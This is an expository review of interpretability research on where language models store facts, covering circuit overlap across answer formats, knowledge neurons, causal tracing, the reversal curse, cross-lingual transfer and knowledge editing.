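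Suppose researchers switch off a component that is active only for the English question, and the model then gets that question wrong but still answers the Chinese one correctly. The model might store a separate copy of the fact for each language, or it might store one copy and use that component to retrieve it in English. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by switching off components that both questions use. If there is one copy, switching off some small set of these shared components should remove the fact in both languages and leave other facts intact. If there are two copies, no such set should exist, and any change to shared components that disrupts both answers should disrupt many others as well.

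Patching is informative only if the vector is copied before the model recalls the fact. A vector copied from the English run after that point already contains "Ottawa", so it would correct the Chinese answer whether the two languages share one copy of the fact or use separate copies. A vector that identifies Canada but not yet its capital is a better test, because researchers can then check which components the model uses to recall the capital.

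### One question or five

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) compared the components a model uses when it gives a fact alone and when it gives the same fact in a longer answer. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most viewed pages and half from the least viewed. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long question covering the same five facts. For example, one short question about the Punic Wars asks which two powers fought, and the long question asks for a discussion of the wars that includes this and the other four facts.

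The 16 models had 1 to 12 billion parameters and always chose the most probable next token. For nearly all of them, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong on 73 to 78 percent of the 3,000 facts. Marking errors probably account for some of the mismatches. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which marked the answers, agreed with a human annotator on 92.0 percent of the short ones and 94.8 percent of the long ones. If its errors in the two formats were independent, they would make about 12 percent of consistent pairs of answers look inconsistent.

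Islam and colleagues conclude from the narrow range that larger models are no more consistent. They also report a signed score, which adds a point for each fact that is right in both formats, subtracts a point for each that is wrong in both, and takes the average. It was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51. But this score is only accuracy in another form:

signed score = accuracy on short questions + accuracy on long questions − 1.

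A negative score therefore means that the model's average accuracy was below 50 percent. The next table shows the two ends of the range if 75 percent of facts matched at both. The last row assumes that a model is equally accurate in both formats and that its results in one are unrelated to its results in the other.

| | Signed score −0.01 | Signed score −0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 37% | 12% |
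| Wrong in both formats | 38% | 63% |
| Right in only one | 25% | 25% |
| Matches expected by chance | 50% | 63% |

The more accurate model beats chance by 25 points and the less accurate one by only 12, so two models with similar match rates can still differ in consistency.

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3 percent for the first requested fact to 30.1 percent for the fifth. Islam and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of handling several requests at once. However, most models answered only 30 to 50 percent of the short questions correctly, so the facts requested first were probably easier than average. Comparing accuracy at each position with accuracy on the same facts asked alone would show how much of the fall the long format causes.

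They also found that right and wrong answers tended to come in runs. Accuracy was 57 percent after four right answers in a row, compared with 30 percent after a wrong answer. It was 24 percent after three wrong answers in a row, compared with 45 percent after a right one. They interpret this as momentum, in which each answer affects the next, but differences between topics could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of facts right on half the topics and 20 percent on the other half, and no answer affects any other. Four right answers in a row make it very likely that the topic is easy, so accuracy would then be 60 percent, compared with 33 percent after a wrong answer. It would be about 25 percent after three wrong answers in a row and 50 percent after a right one.

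### Comparing the circuits

Islam and colleagues then examined four Qwen models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. They switched off one attention head or MLP layer at a time and measured the effect on the score of each token in the answer:

importance = (normal score − score without the component) ÷ normal score.

Starting with the most important component, they added others until the set recovered at least 90 percent of the normal score. This set is the token's circuit. Two of their six measures of similarity compare which components belong to the circuits for the short and long questions:

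containment = shared components ÷ components in the smaller circuit

overlap = shared components ÷ components in at least one circuit.

If a circuit with four components shares two of them with a circuit of six, containment is 2/4, or 0.5, and overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. The other four measures are correlations between the importance scores for the two questions. The researchers calculated them separately for attention heads and MLP layers, once from the scores and once from their rank order. An answer may have several tokens, and their order may differ between formats, so the researchers paired the tokens in the way that gave the highest total similarity.

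For each model, they compared 30 facts that it got right in both formats with 30 that it got right in only one. The circuits were more similar for the consistent facts on all six measures, but the differences in shared components were small. Average containment was 0.552 for consistent facts and 0.499 for inconsistent ones, and average overlap was 0.316 and 0.272. Even when a model was right both times, its two circuits had, on average, less than a third of their components in common. If low overlap were a sign of separate copies, the models would also have separate copies of the facts they answer consistently.

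A simple classifier then used the six measures to predict which group a fact belonged to. The paper's abstract reports 78 percent accuracy, while the main text reports 76 percent. Both figures are clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, since each group had 120 facts. The baseline would be higher in an unbalanced sample. In the table above, always predicting "right in both" would be correct for 60 percent of the facts that the more accurate model got right at least once. For the less accurate model, always predicting "right in only one" would be correct for 68 percent. The classifier also doesn't cover facts that a model gets wrong in both formats, which make up most of the matches.

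The rank correlation for attention heads was the best single predictor. In the combined classifier, one of the correlations based on scores rather than ranks had a negative weight, and Islam and colleagues take this to mean that similar magnitudes predict inconsistency. That is unlikely, because every measure was higher for the consistent facts, and negative weights are common when a classifier's inputs carry much of the same information.

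Several factors besides storage could explain the classifier's success. An easy fact is more likely to be right in both formats, and may also give a strong, steady signal that makes its circuits easier to measure. A long answer has more tokens to get wrong and more tokens to match. The study reports no control for difficulty or length. Position may also matter, since facts requested fifth were wrong more often and came after much more text.

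The inconsistent facts are also harder to interpret because the model gave the right answer in one format and a different answer in the other. It might need different components to produce different words, regardless of where it stores the fact. Measuring only the right token doesn't solve this, because the importance formula divides by that token's score, which is probably low when the model answers incorrectly. Facts with the same wrong answer in both formats would make a useful comparison. If their circuits were as similar across formats as those for facts answered correctly in both, the measures would be detecting repeated answers rather than stored facts.

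Islam and colleagues also did not test the long question with the short question's circuit switched off. The experiment therefore shows that similar processing tends to accompany consistent answers, but not that different processing causes inconsistent ones.

### Neurons for grammar

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched for knowledge neurons for grammar, using the same kind of attribution method as Chen and colleagues. For example, BERT should prefer "those" to "that" in "Carl cures those horses". The method identified one neuron for "these" and "those" with every noun tested, and another for "this" with 93 percent of nouns and for "that" with 75 percent. By the standard that earlier work had applied to facts, this would mean that BERT stores the difference between singular and plural in two neurons.

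The search finds few neurons partly because it adjusts its threshold until between two and five remain. Niu and colleagues therefore added a measure that needs no threshold, and grammar and facts still appeared about equally localised. The neurons for both were also in the same upper layers.

Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which is not plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron seems to respond to which words occur together rather than to a rule. Editing the neurons also had a weak effect, overturning at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices between the right and wrong word.

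Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer. After ROME had changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still gave Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". When ROME changed the person who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still gave a dentist as the person who treats "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

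If they are right, different neurons for two paraphrases are not evidence that the model stores the fact twice, since the neurons may only be responding to different phrases. But a model that had only a separate pattern for each phrase would behave much as if it stored separate copies of the fact. The failed edits are equally ambiguous, because ROME may have changed one of several copies, or added a new response to one phrase and left the original fact untouched.

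### Where an edit works

If researchers could locate a fact reliably, we might expect edits to work best at that location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Choe and colleagues also used:

tracing effect = probability regained by restoring a part ÷ probability lost to the noise.

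For the Space Needle, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding noise lowered it to 0.001. If restoring one group of layers raised it to 0.462, recovering half of the lost probability, the tracing effect there would be 0.5. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer.

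The tracing effect at a layer was almost unrelated to the success of edits there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 could change them.

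The 94.7 percent is less striking than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was therefore probably between the last layer and all the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But success at nearly every layer is also a reason not to treat a working edit as evidence that the fact is stored where the edit was made. An edit anywhere between the question and the output can change the answer without changing the stored fact.

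Hase and colleagues also tried edits that more closely resembled tracing. In the closest version, they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing then predicted the edits' success to some extent, but choosing an early or middle layer for every fact still worked better than following the tracing results. They conclude that understanding a model's mechanism may not always help researchers change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues accept the results but reject this conclusion. They argue that the problem is looking only at MLP layers, and that a fuller account that includes attention would help.

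Later results are mixed. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons gave better edits than earlier methods based on causal tracing, so a finer search may be more useful for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing results and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in layers where tracing found little.

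Even a close match would not prove that the model stores the fact at that location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied how truthfully Alpaca-7B answers questions in general, not how it stores particular facts. They used probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a standard steering method, changing these heads made answers more truthful, while changing 16 random heads often did nothing. But when the researchers trained the best possible change for each set, random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 single heads and found five that each worked as well as adjusting the whole model, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

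Tracing also gives different locations for different wordings. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The paper takes these results as a reason to doubt that tracing can identify a single layer, rather than as evidence that the fact is stored in three places. The third sentence could also reasonably end in "France" or "Europe", so it is not quite equivalent to the other two.

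### Neurons shared between languages

In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched four models, including LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, for neurons that several forms of a question share, which they call language-agnostic knowledge neurons. They used 7,849 facts in seven languages, with several wordings in each. They scored every neuron with a formula like the one Chen and colleagues used to find steadily active neurons, but based on attribution instead of activation. They applied it first across the wordings in each language, then across the languages. A high score means that the neuron contributes to the right answer in every language, so the search is designed to find shared neurons if there are any.

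Cao and colleagues set the weights of these neurons to zero to test whether the models depend on them. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8b, averaged over the seven languages. The middle row shows the results for an earlier method, which finds neurons in each language separately and keeps those the languages share.

| Neurons erased | Fact lost | Fact lost in other wordings | Unrelated answers unchanged |
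|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41% | 36% | 7% |
| Common to separate searches | 50% | 45% | 9% |
| High score across languages | 68% | 62% | 10% |

Erasing the high-scoring neurons caused losses of between 62 and 81 percent in every language. But it also changed about nine in ten unrelated answers, so the losses are weak evidence of a shared store for one particular fact. Cao and colleagues attribute this damage to the large number of neurons they had to edit. The figures are also hard to reconcile, since erasing random neurons left most of the target facts intact but changed 93 percent of unrelated answers. The measure of unrelated answers may count trivial changes.

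A similar problem arose when the researchers tried to replace a fact. They edited the shared neurons using the English form of a new answer, and LLaMA3-8b then gave that answer 72 percent of the time across the seven languages. The same edit to random neurons worked 46 percent of the time. Since it worked so often on random neurons, the edit must be promoting the new answer directly, at least in part, rather than replacing a stored fact.

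Doubling the neurons' activity appeared to recover facts that the model had failed to retrieve. In the paper's example, LLaMA3-8b correctly answered in English that Istanbul Airport is named after Istanbul, but got this wrong in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean until the researchers amplified the shared neurons. On one relation in Finnish, this corrected 45 percent of the model's errors. However, the researchers had used the right answer to choose the neurons, and amplifying neurons that promote a word makes that word more likely. To test whether this explains the result, researchers could choose neurons for a wrong answer in the same way and double their activity. If the wrong answer then appeared just as often, the corrections would not be evidence that the model had stored the right one.

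Shared neurons were most concentrated in the last few layers, where the logit lens shows answers becoming specific to one language. This is another reason to suspect that many of these neurons help produce the answer rather than store the fact.

### Experts that a fact depends on

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) used inconsistent answers to find the components a model needs to recall a fact. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers studied GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion. Both have 128 experts per layer and use eight for each token. The 783 questions came from ECLeKTic and two other collections, in 12, 31 or 42 languages.

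For each question, the researchers compared the languages in which the model answered correctly with those in which it didn't, and looked for experts that it used more when it was right. They subtracted each expert's average use in a language, so that an expert for French grammar would not stand out merely because the model answered correctly in French. They also excluded the first and last layers, and experts that were prominent for many questions. An expert had to pass a statistical test and show a large enough difference between the two groups' medians. This meant it had to be more active than usual in at least half of the languages with right answers, which ruled out experts used in only one of many languages.

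They then switched off all the selected experts for a question, about 20 of GLM's 5,760, and asked the question again in every language.

| Experts switched off | Right answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Right answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Selected for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row distinguishes this experiment from the one on shared neurons. Experts selected for another question did little more damage than random ones, so a general breakdown of the model does not explain the large losses in the first row. A small set of components was important for one question in several languages, which is hard to explain if every language has an entirely separate copy of the fact.

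For 18 percent of the questions, GLM no longer answered correctly in any language. It had originally answered each question correctly in about 10 languages on average. If each right answer were lost independently with a probability of 48 percent, all ten would be lost less than once in a thousand times. This comparison is rough because many of the 18 percent may be questions that GLM had answered correctly in only two or three languages. Counting joint losses separately for questions with ten or more right answers would better test whether answers in different languages are lost together.

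Switching off experts left about half of GLM's right answers intact, and Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the model often has a backup route. It also corrected 3 to 4 percent of wrong answers, more than the roughly 2 percent that changed between ordinary runs, so the model can evidently reach an answer by a new route when the usual one is blocked. But the surviving answers could also come from another copy of the fact. Switching off experts did much less damage when the model had been right in more than 80 percent of languages. The method cannot be applied to facts that a model gets right in every language, which may be the ones with the most copies or routes.

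The experts may not store the fact either. Bandarkar and colleagues note that an expert could instead support some step in retrieving it. For example, the experts for a question about a Hindi poet might be the ones that recognise the poet's name. The researchers briefly tried to make the router use the selected experts more in every language, but this did not improve the answers. They think the experts need information from earlier layers that was missing when the model got the question wrong, which would make the error a retrieval failure. By contrast, amplifying the shared neurons did correct answers, but those neurons had been chosen for their effect on the right word.

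The method also worked with 11 English wordings in place of translations, though less well. GLM lost 34.5 percent of its right answers with the English wordings and 50.1 percent with 31 languages on the same questions. Qwen lost 18.2 percent with the wordings and 34.5 percent with the languages, even though the searches selected about nine experts per question in both cases. Different English wordings therefore also seem to depend on some of the same experts.

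### Telling two copies from two routes

To distinguish copies from routes, researchers would have to test related facts as well as different forms of the same fact. Switching off part of the route for English questions should affect answers to other English questions, whereas switching off a stored copy of Canada's capital should affect only answers that use that fact. Suppose a model reliably answers all the questions below, and researchers switch off a small set of components. Which answers change should depend on what those components do.

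| Role of the components | Canada's capital, in English | Canada's capital, in Chinese | Canada's currency, in English | Australia's capital, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the only copy of the fact | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Store an English copy | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Recognise "Canada" in English | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Recognise "capital" in English | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |

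Bandarkar and colleagues came closest to this design, but their comparison questions were random and did not share a subject or a relation with the original. The experts they selected could therefore belong to a route that the model uses to recognise the subject in several languages. Also asking about Canada's currency in Chinese would reveal such a route.

A result like the second row would not establish separate copies, because the model might have an English route that serves only this fact. Researchers would also have to find a matching set of components for Chinese, and look for a shared set and fail to find one. They would need to switch off the sets together as well as separately, in case the model can use both copies to answer either question. They should select components with some wordings and test them with others, to avoid choosing ones that only respond to a particular phrase.

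Patching could show which components act too late to store the fact. Researchers would copy the vector at the last token of the English question into a run on an unrelated question, one layer at a time. If the vector from a given layer is enough to make the model answer "Ottawa", the model has already recalled the fact by that layer, and later components mainly handle the output.

Researchers could first try the whole procedure on small models like those that Blum and colleagues trained on two invented languages, where they know which facts appeared in which language. If a model learned a fact in only one language but can answer in both, it could not have learned a second copy from text in the other language. A test that still reported two copies would be counting two ways of retrieving the fact as two copies of it.

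## Whether a fact learned or edited in one form carries over to others

Researchers rarely know which forms of a fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, but they can choose the form when they train a model themselves or add facts to an already trained one. A correct answer in any other form must then come from transfer or a guess.

### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns "A is B" can also answer questions that start from B. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in one group of 30 facts and after it in another. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The training text also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such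 sentences can be reversed.

| Order in training | Right answers, same order | Right answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model could score zero on facts it had partly learned, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training text, and found no detectable difference. If the model had learned the reverse link but failed to output it, the right name would probably have been more likely than a random one, so the model seems not to have learned the link at all. Training on more facts or with other settings did not help. GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the problem is what a model learns from a sentence during training, not whether it can understand the sentence.

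The researchers then tested real facts by asking GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered 79 percent of these requests correctly, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name, it identified the child in only 33 percent of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. This result is harder to interpret than that of the first experiment, because the test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, and the researchers did not know how often its training text had put the parent first.

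Later studies trace the failure to the order of words in training. When the text puts a name before its description, a model that learns by predicting the next word is trained to produce the description after the name, but never the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses this mathematically in a simplified model, where the two directions use separate blocks of a weight matrix. Training on one direction leaves the other block at zero, so the right name scores no higher than any wrong one, as in GPT-3. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

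Changing what the model has to predict can therefore help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, correctly answered about 80 percent of one set of reversed questions, while Llama answered none. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards. They kept names intact, so the film sentence would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". Their models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

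Such remedies may work by teaching the model the fact a second time. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models trained to use context on both sides of a missing word. These models answered reverse questions only if training had made them predict the name the question asked for. The researchers found little sign of a single representation that served both directions, and their probes were consistent with two distinct entries. But the different representations could also belong to two routes to one stored fact, as with neurons for different paraphrases.

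The gap is much smaller in recent leading models, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Thinking nearly closed it for GPT-5 on WikiProfile. But GPT-5's training data may have included many of these facts in both orders, so the result doesn't show that it can reverse a fact it was trained on in only one order.

### Biographies in one wording and in several

Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases always kept the name and description in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, varied the order of information as well as the wording. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, and wrote six-sentence biographies of them. They trained a small model from scratch on the biographies alone, then on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they tested it with questions about the other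 half, for whom it had been trained only on the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five with the same sentences, in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with different wordings, in different orders | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the words leading up to a detail, it predicted the detail's first token more than 99 percent of the time. But it could not answer questions about these details, except for some about birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the text. A model more than five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

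To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's last layer as it read a biography. With a single biography per person, a probe identified the employer correctly about 2 percent of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached 100 percent. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, its accuracy was nearly 100 percent before the text had mentioned any of the six details.

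The first model had apparently learned to predict a person's employer from the preceding sentences, for example by associating a certain birth date and university with Meta. A question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. A second set of probes, given only the name, was accurate for the models that answered questions well and inaccurate for the others.

A failure to retrieve a fact can begin with how the model stored it. Both models had stored the employer somewhere in their parameters, since both could complete the biography, but the one trained on varied wording had linked it to the person, while the second had linked it to the surrounding text. Training the second model on questions about 50,000 people did not help it answer the same questions about everyone else. This training should have helped if varied wording improved only a model's access to facts. Probes given only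 a name also failed, and a misunderstood question can't explain that failure. The probe evidence is weaker than the training evidence because a probe can miss information that the model has.

This complicates the distinction Calderon and colleagues drew between encoding and recall. The model trained on single biographies would pass their test of encoding for nearly every fact but fail to answer most of the direct questions. Some of the recall failures on WikiProfile could have the same cause.

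Not every fact has to appear in several wordings. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people who still had only one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to link details to names, and then done the same for everyone. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Including questions about half of the people from the start of training did, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6 percent even with single biographies. A large commercial model is trained on many varied biographies and questions, so it may store facts about even rarely mentioned people in a usable way.

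How far these findings apply to large models depends on whether large models store facts as small ones do. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies, partly because earlier work found that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large models do.

### The same facts in several languages

Allen-Zhu and Li also added French translations of the biographies, which raised accuracy to about 40 percent. But translations in the training text let a model learn the same fact in both languages, so this result doesn't show whether a fact that appears in only one language carries over to the other.

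In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested publicly released checkpoints of OLMo-7B, which are copies of the model saved during training, on 1,197 facts from the KLAR dataset in 12 languages. Accuracy in English reached about 80 percent after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps and then hardly rose. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off sooner, usually within 2,000 steps. Catalan, French and Spanish, which share an alphabet with English, continued to improve.

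For each fact, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its object in the relevant language. The model was more likely to answer correctly when there were more of these documents. Across all languages, the logarithm of the count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The researchers conclude that models learn most facts from frequent mentions in each language.

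To find facts that might have transferred from English, the researchers chose the document count in each language that best separated right answers from wrong ones, then looked at the right answers below that cut-off. In Japanese, the cut-off was 352 documents, and the model got 212 facts below it right. The model's vectors for such facts were also more similar to the English ones than were its vectors for rare facts it got wrong.

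The number of transferred facts could be too high or too low. Many of the surprising right answers concern continents and religions, which are easy to guess because there are few possible answers. Some cut-offs are also high. In Arabic the cut-off is 3,485 documents, so a fact found in 3,000 counts as rare. When a model gets most facts in a language wrong, a high cut-off can be the best predictor because it predicts failure nearly every time. Right answers below it are then poor evidence of transfer.

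#### Removing facts from one language

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed mentions of facts from the training data instead of counting them. They continued training a small English model on Persian text, after deleting sentences related to 500 facts. They then tested which of five answers the model assigned the highest probability in Persian. They chose wrong answers similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

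| Persian training text | Right in Persian, among facts right in English | Right in Persian, among facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Without sentences that name the subject | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Complete | 59.7% | 32.1% |

Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by about 32 points on facts the model knew in English. The gain was 12 points when the subject's name never appeared in the Persian text, so by this estimate a little under two-fifths of the improvement could have come from English. Deleting a similar number of sentences at random did not lower accuracy, so the smaller amount of text can't explain the losses.

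Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in English. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred, while 46 to 51 percent of facts transferred for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions. But the experiment makes transfer unusually difficult, since the model has to recognise a Persian name it has never seen. When the researchers put the names back in neutral sentences, accuracy fell to 35.6 percent, so familiarity with the name was not enough. Neutral sentences don't show which English name the Persian one corresponds to, though, so the problem could still be recognising the subject.

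#### What a document in another language is worth

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* puts a value on transfer. Its authors planted 2,048 invented facts in the training text of new models, each a chosen number of times in each language. They then estimated *a* and *b* in the formula

accuracy = baseline + *a* × documents in the question's language + *b* × documents in the other language.

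The ratio *b* ÷ *a* is the value of a document in the other language relative to one in the language of the question. For English and Arabic, it averaged 0.9 percent in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9 percent in one with 7 billion. At 0.9 percent, about 110 documents in the other language would help a model as much as one in the language of the question.

This effect occurs even without differences in grammar or culture. The researchers made a second copy of English in which every token had a different number, so the model treated "Canada" in the two copies as unrelated symbols. The value of a document in the other copy was about zero, even for a model with 7 billion parameters. When half of each token's vector was the same in both copies, the value rose to 82.7 percent. The shared names in Blum and colleagues' invented languages may have helped their models in the same way.

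For real languages, shared tokens helped less. Replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary, without changing the word order, raised the value from 0.9 to 12.6 percent. A scrambled dictionary raised it to only 3.0 percent, so the words had to share meanings as well as tokens.

These results are strong evidence that models can learn facts separately in each language, but they don't rule out retrieval failure. Arabic documents might store a fact that an English question can't retrieve until a few English documents connect the two. The Arabic documents would then help only in combination with English ones, which the formula can't capture because it adds their separate effects together. The models were also never trained on the same document in both languages, as commercial models are, and this difference may be one reason the leading commercial models transferred most of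 their facts on ECLeKTic.

### Edits across wordings and languages

Researchers can use knowledge editing to add a fact to a trained model in exactly one form. They usually test the edit with the same question, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated question. In an example from *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), the edit concerns which fictional universe Superman belongs to, and the paraphrase asks which one he exists in.

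In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) compared edits in Chinese and English. They wrote 1,010 false facts about subjects such as Chinese history and literature, then used several methods to insert 1,000 of them at a time. The table shows how well Llama3-8B's answers matched the new facts after editing with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that changes many facts at once.

| Language of the edit | Same question | Paraphrase in the same language | Question in the other language |
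|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 56.7% | 19.6% |
| English | 75.5% | 39.1% | 44.4% |

MEMIT's edits may barely transfer between English and Chinese, although English edits appear to carry over to Chinese much better than Chinese edits do to English. The score is the share of matching tokens, and a model can match some tokens without having learned the new fact. After edits with another method, PMET, Llama3-8B scored about 42 to 43 percent in Chinese and 20 percent in English, whichever language the edits were in, so those edits can hardly have worked. If a model that has learned nothing gets these scores, they account for nearly all of MEMIT's apparent transfer. Paraphrases kept roughly two-thirds of an edit's effect in Chinese and a third in English.

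Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested it in four other languages. With a method called AlphaEdit, the new answer became more probable than the original in 97 percent of cases in English, 90 percent in German, 59 percent in Hindi, 58 percent in Chinese and 54 percent in Urdu. German is the only clear success among the four, because if a model hasn't learned the original fact in Urdu, for example, a false answer may be more probable than the true one about half the time without any edit.

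#### Why an edit misses other questions

All these methods treat an MLP layer as a memory in which one vector, the key, calls up another, the value. An edit changes the layer's weights so that the key from the English question calls up a new value. ROME's effect on a question in another language is then

change received = *α* × change made for the English question,

where *α* measures how closely the two questions' keys match. Verma and colleagues found that *α* reached about 0.4 for German, but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu in every layer. The Hindi question therefore received less than a tenth of the change.

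A stronger edit would not solve the problem, because the Hindi question also needs a different kind of change. Verma and colleagues divide the change it needs into a part in the same direction as the English change, with relative size *γ*, and a part at right angles to it, with relative size *p*. The remaining error is

error = (*γ* − *α*)² + *p*².

With invented values of 0.3 for *γ*, 0.1 for *α* and 0.9 for *p*, the error is 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85. Strengthening the English edit could remove only the 0.04. In the models studied, the part at right angles was the main obstacle. Training the models to give different languages more similar vectors made the keys match considerably better, but only partly improved the transfer of edits.

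Edits can similarly fail to carry over to paraphrases. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) attributes failures to changes in the prompt that move the model's internal activity further than the edit can tolerate. The cause is easiest to see in the model studied in *EngramEdit* (2026), which looks up short sequences of words in a separate memory. An edit updates the entries for particular sequences, so it doesn't directly affect a paraphrase that contains none of them. Most of the paraphrases tested contained at least one.

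#### An edit can leave the old fact in place

Hu and colleagues found that Chinese and English edits produced changes nearly at right angles to each other, and concluded that models store knowledge of the two languages in separate subspaces. Verma and colleagues are more careful and note that an edit does not necessarily change the layer where the model stores the fact.

Suppose a model has stored Canada's capital once, and English and Chinese questions reach it by different routes. An edit adds the response "Rome" to the key that the English question produces. The model now answers "Rome" in English, but the Chinese question doesn't produce that key and still retrieves "Ottawa" from the original store. A model with two copies of the fact would give the same two answers if the edit changed only the English copy.

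*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives direct evidence that old facts can survive edits. Models that seemed to have accepted a new fact went back to the original when specially written text came before the question. Later attention layers were still bringing information about the original answer to the last token. The edit had therefore not replaced the fact, even in the language used to make the edit.

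Changing the format can also expose a shallow edit. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested whether edited models would judge a statement of the new fact to be true, for example that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English. Every editing method did much worse on this test than on one where the model only had to produce the new answer. Some of the drop may come from models' bias toward particular verdicts, but we would also expect a drop if the edit had mainly taught the model to produce a certain word after a certain prompt.

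Hu and colleagues also show that a model can learn one false answer in Chinese and a different one in English, then give each in its own language. This shows that a model can hold two versions of a fact after editing, but not that it held two before. Successful transfer is also ambiguous. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) trains models on parallel text in two languages so that edits in one also change answers in the other, but that training may itself create the link between the languages.

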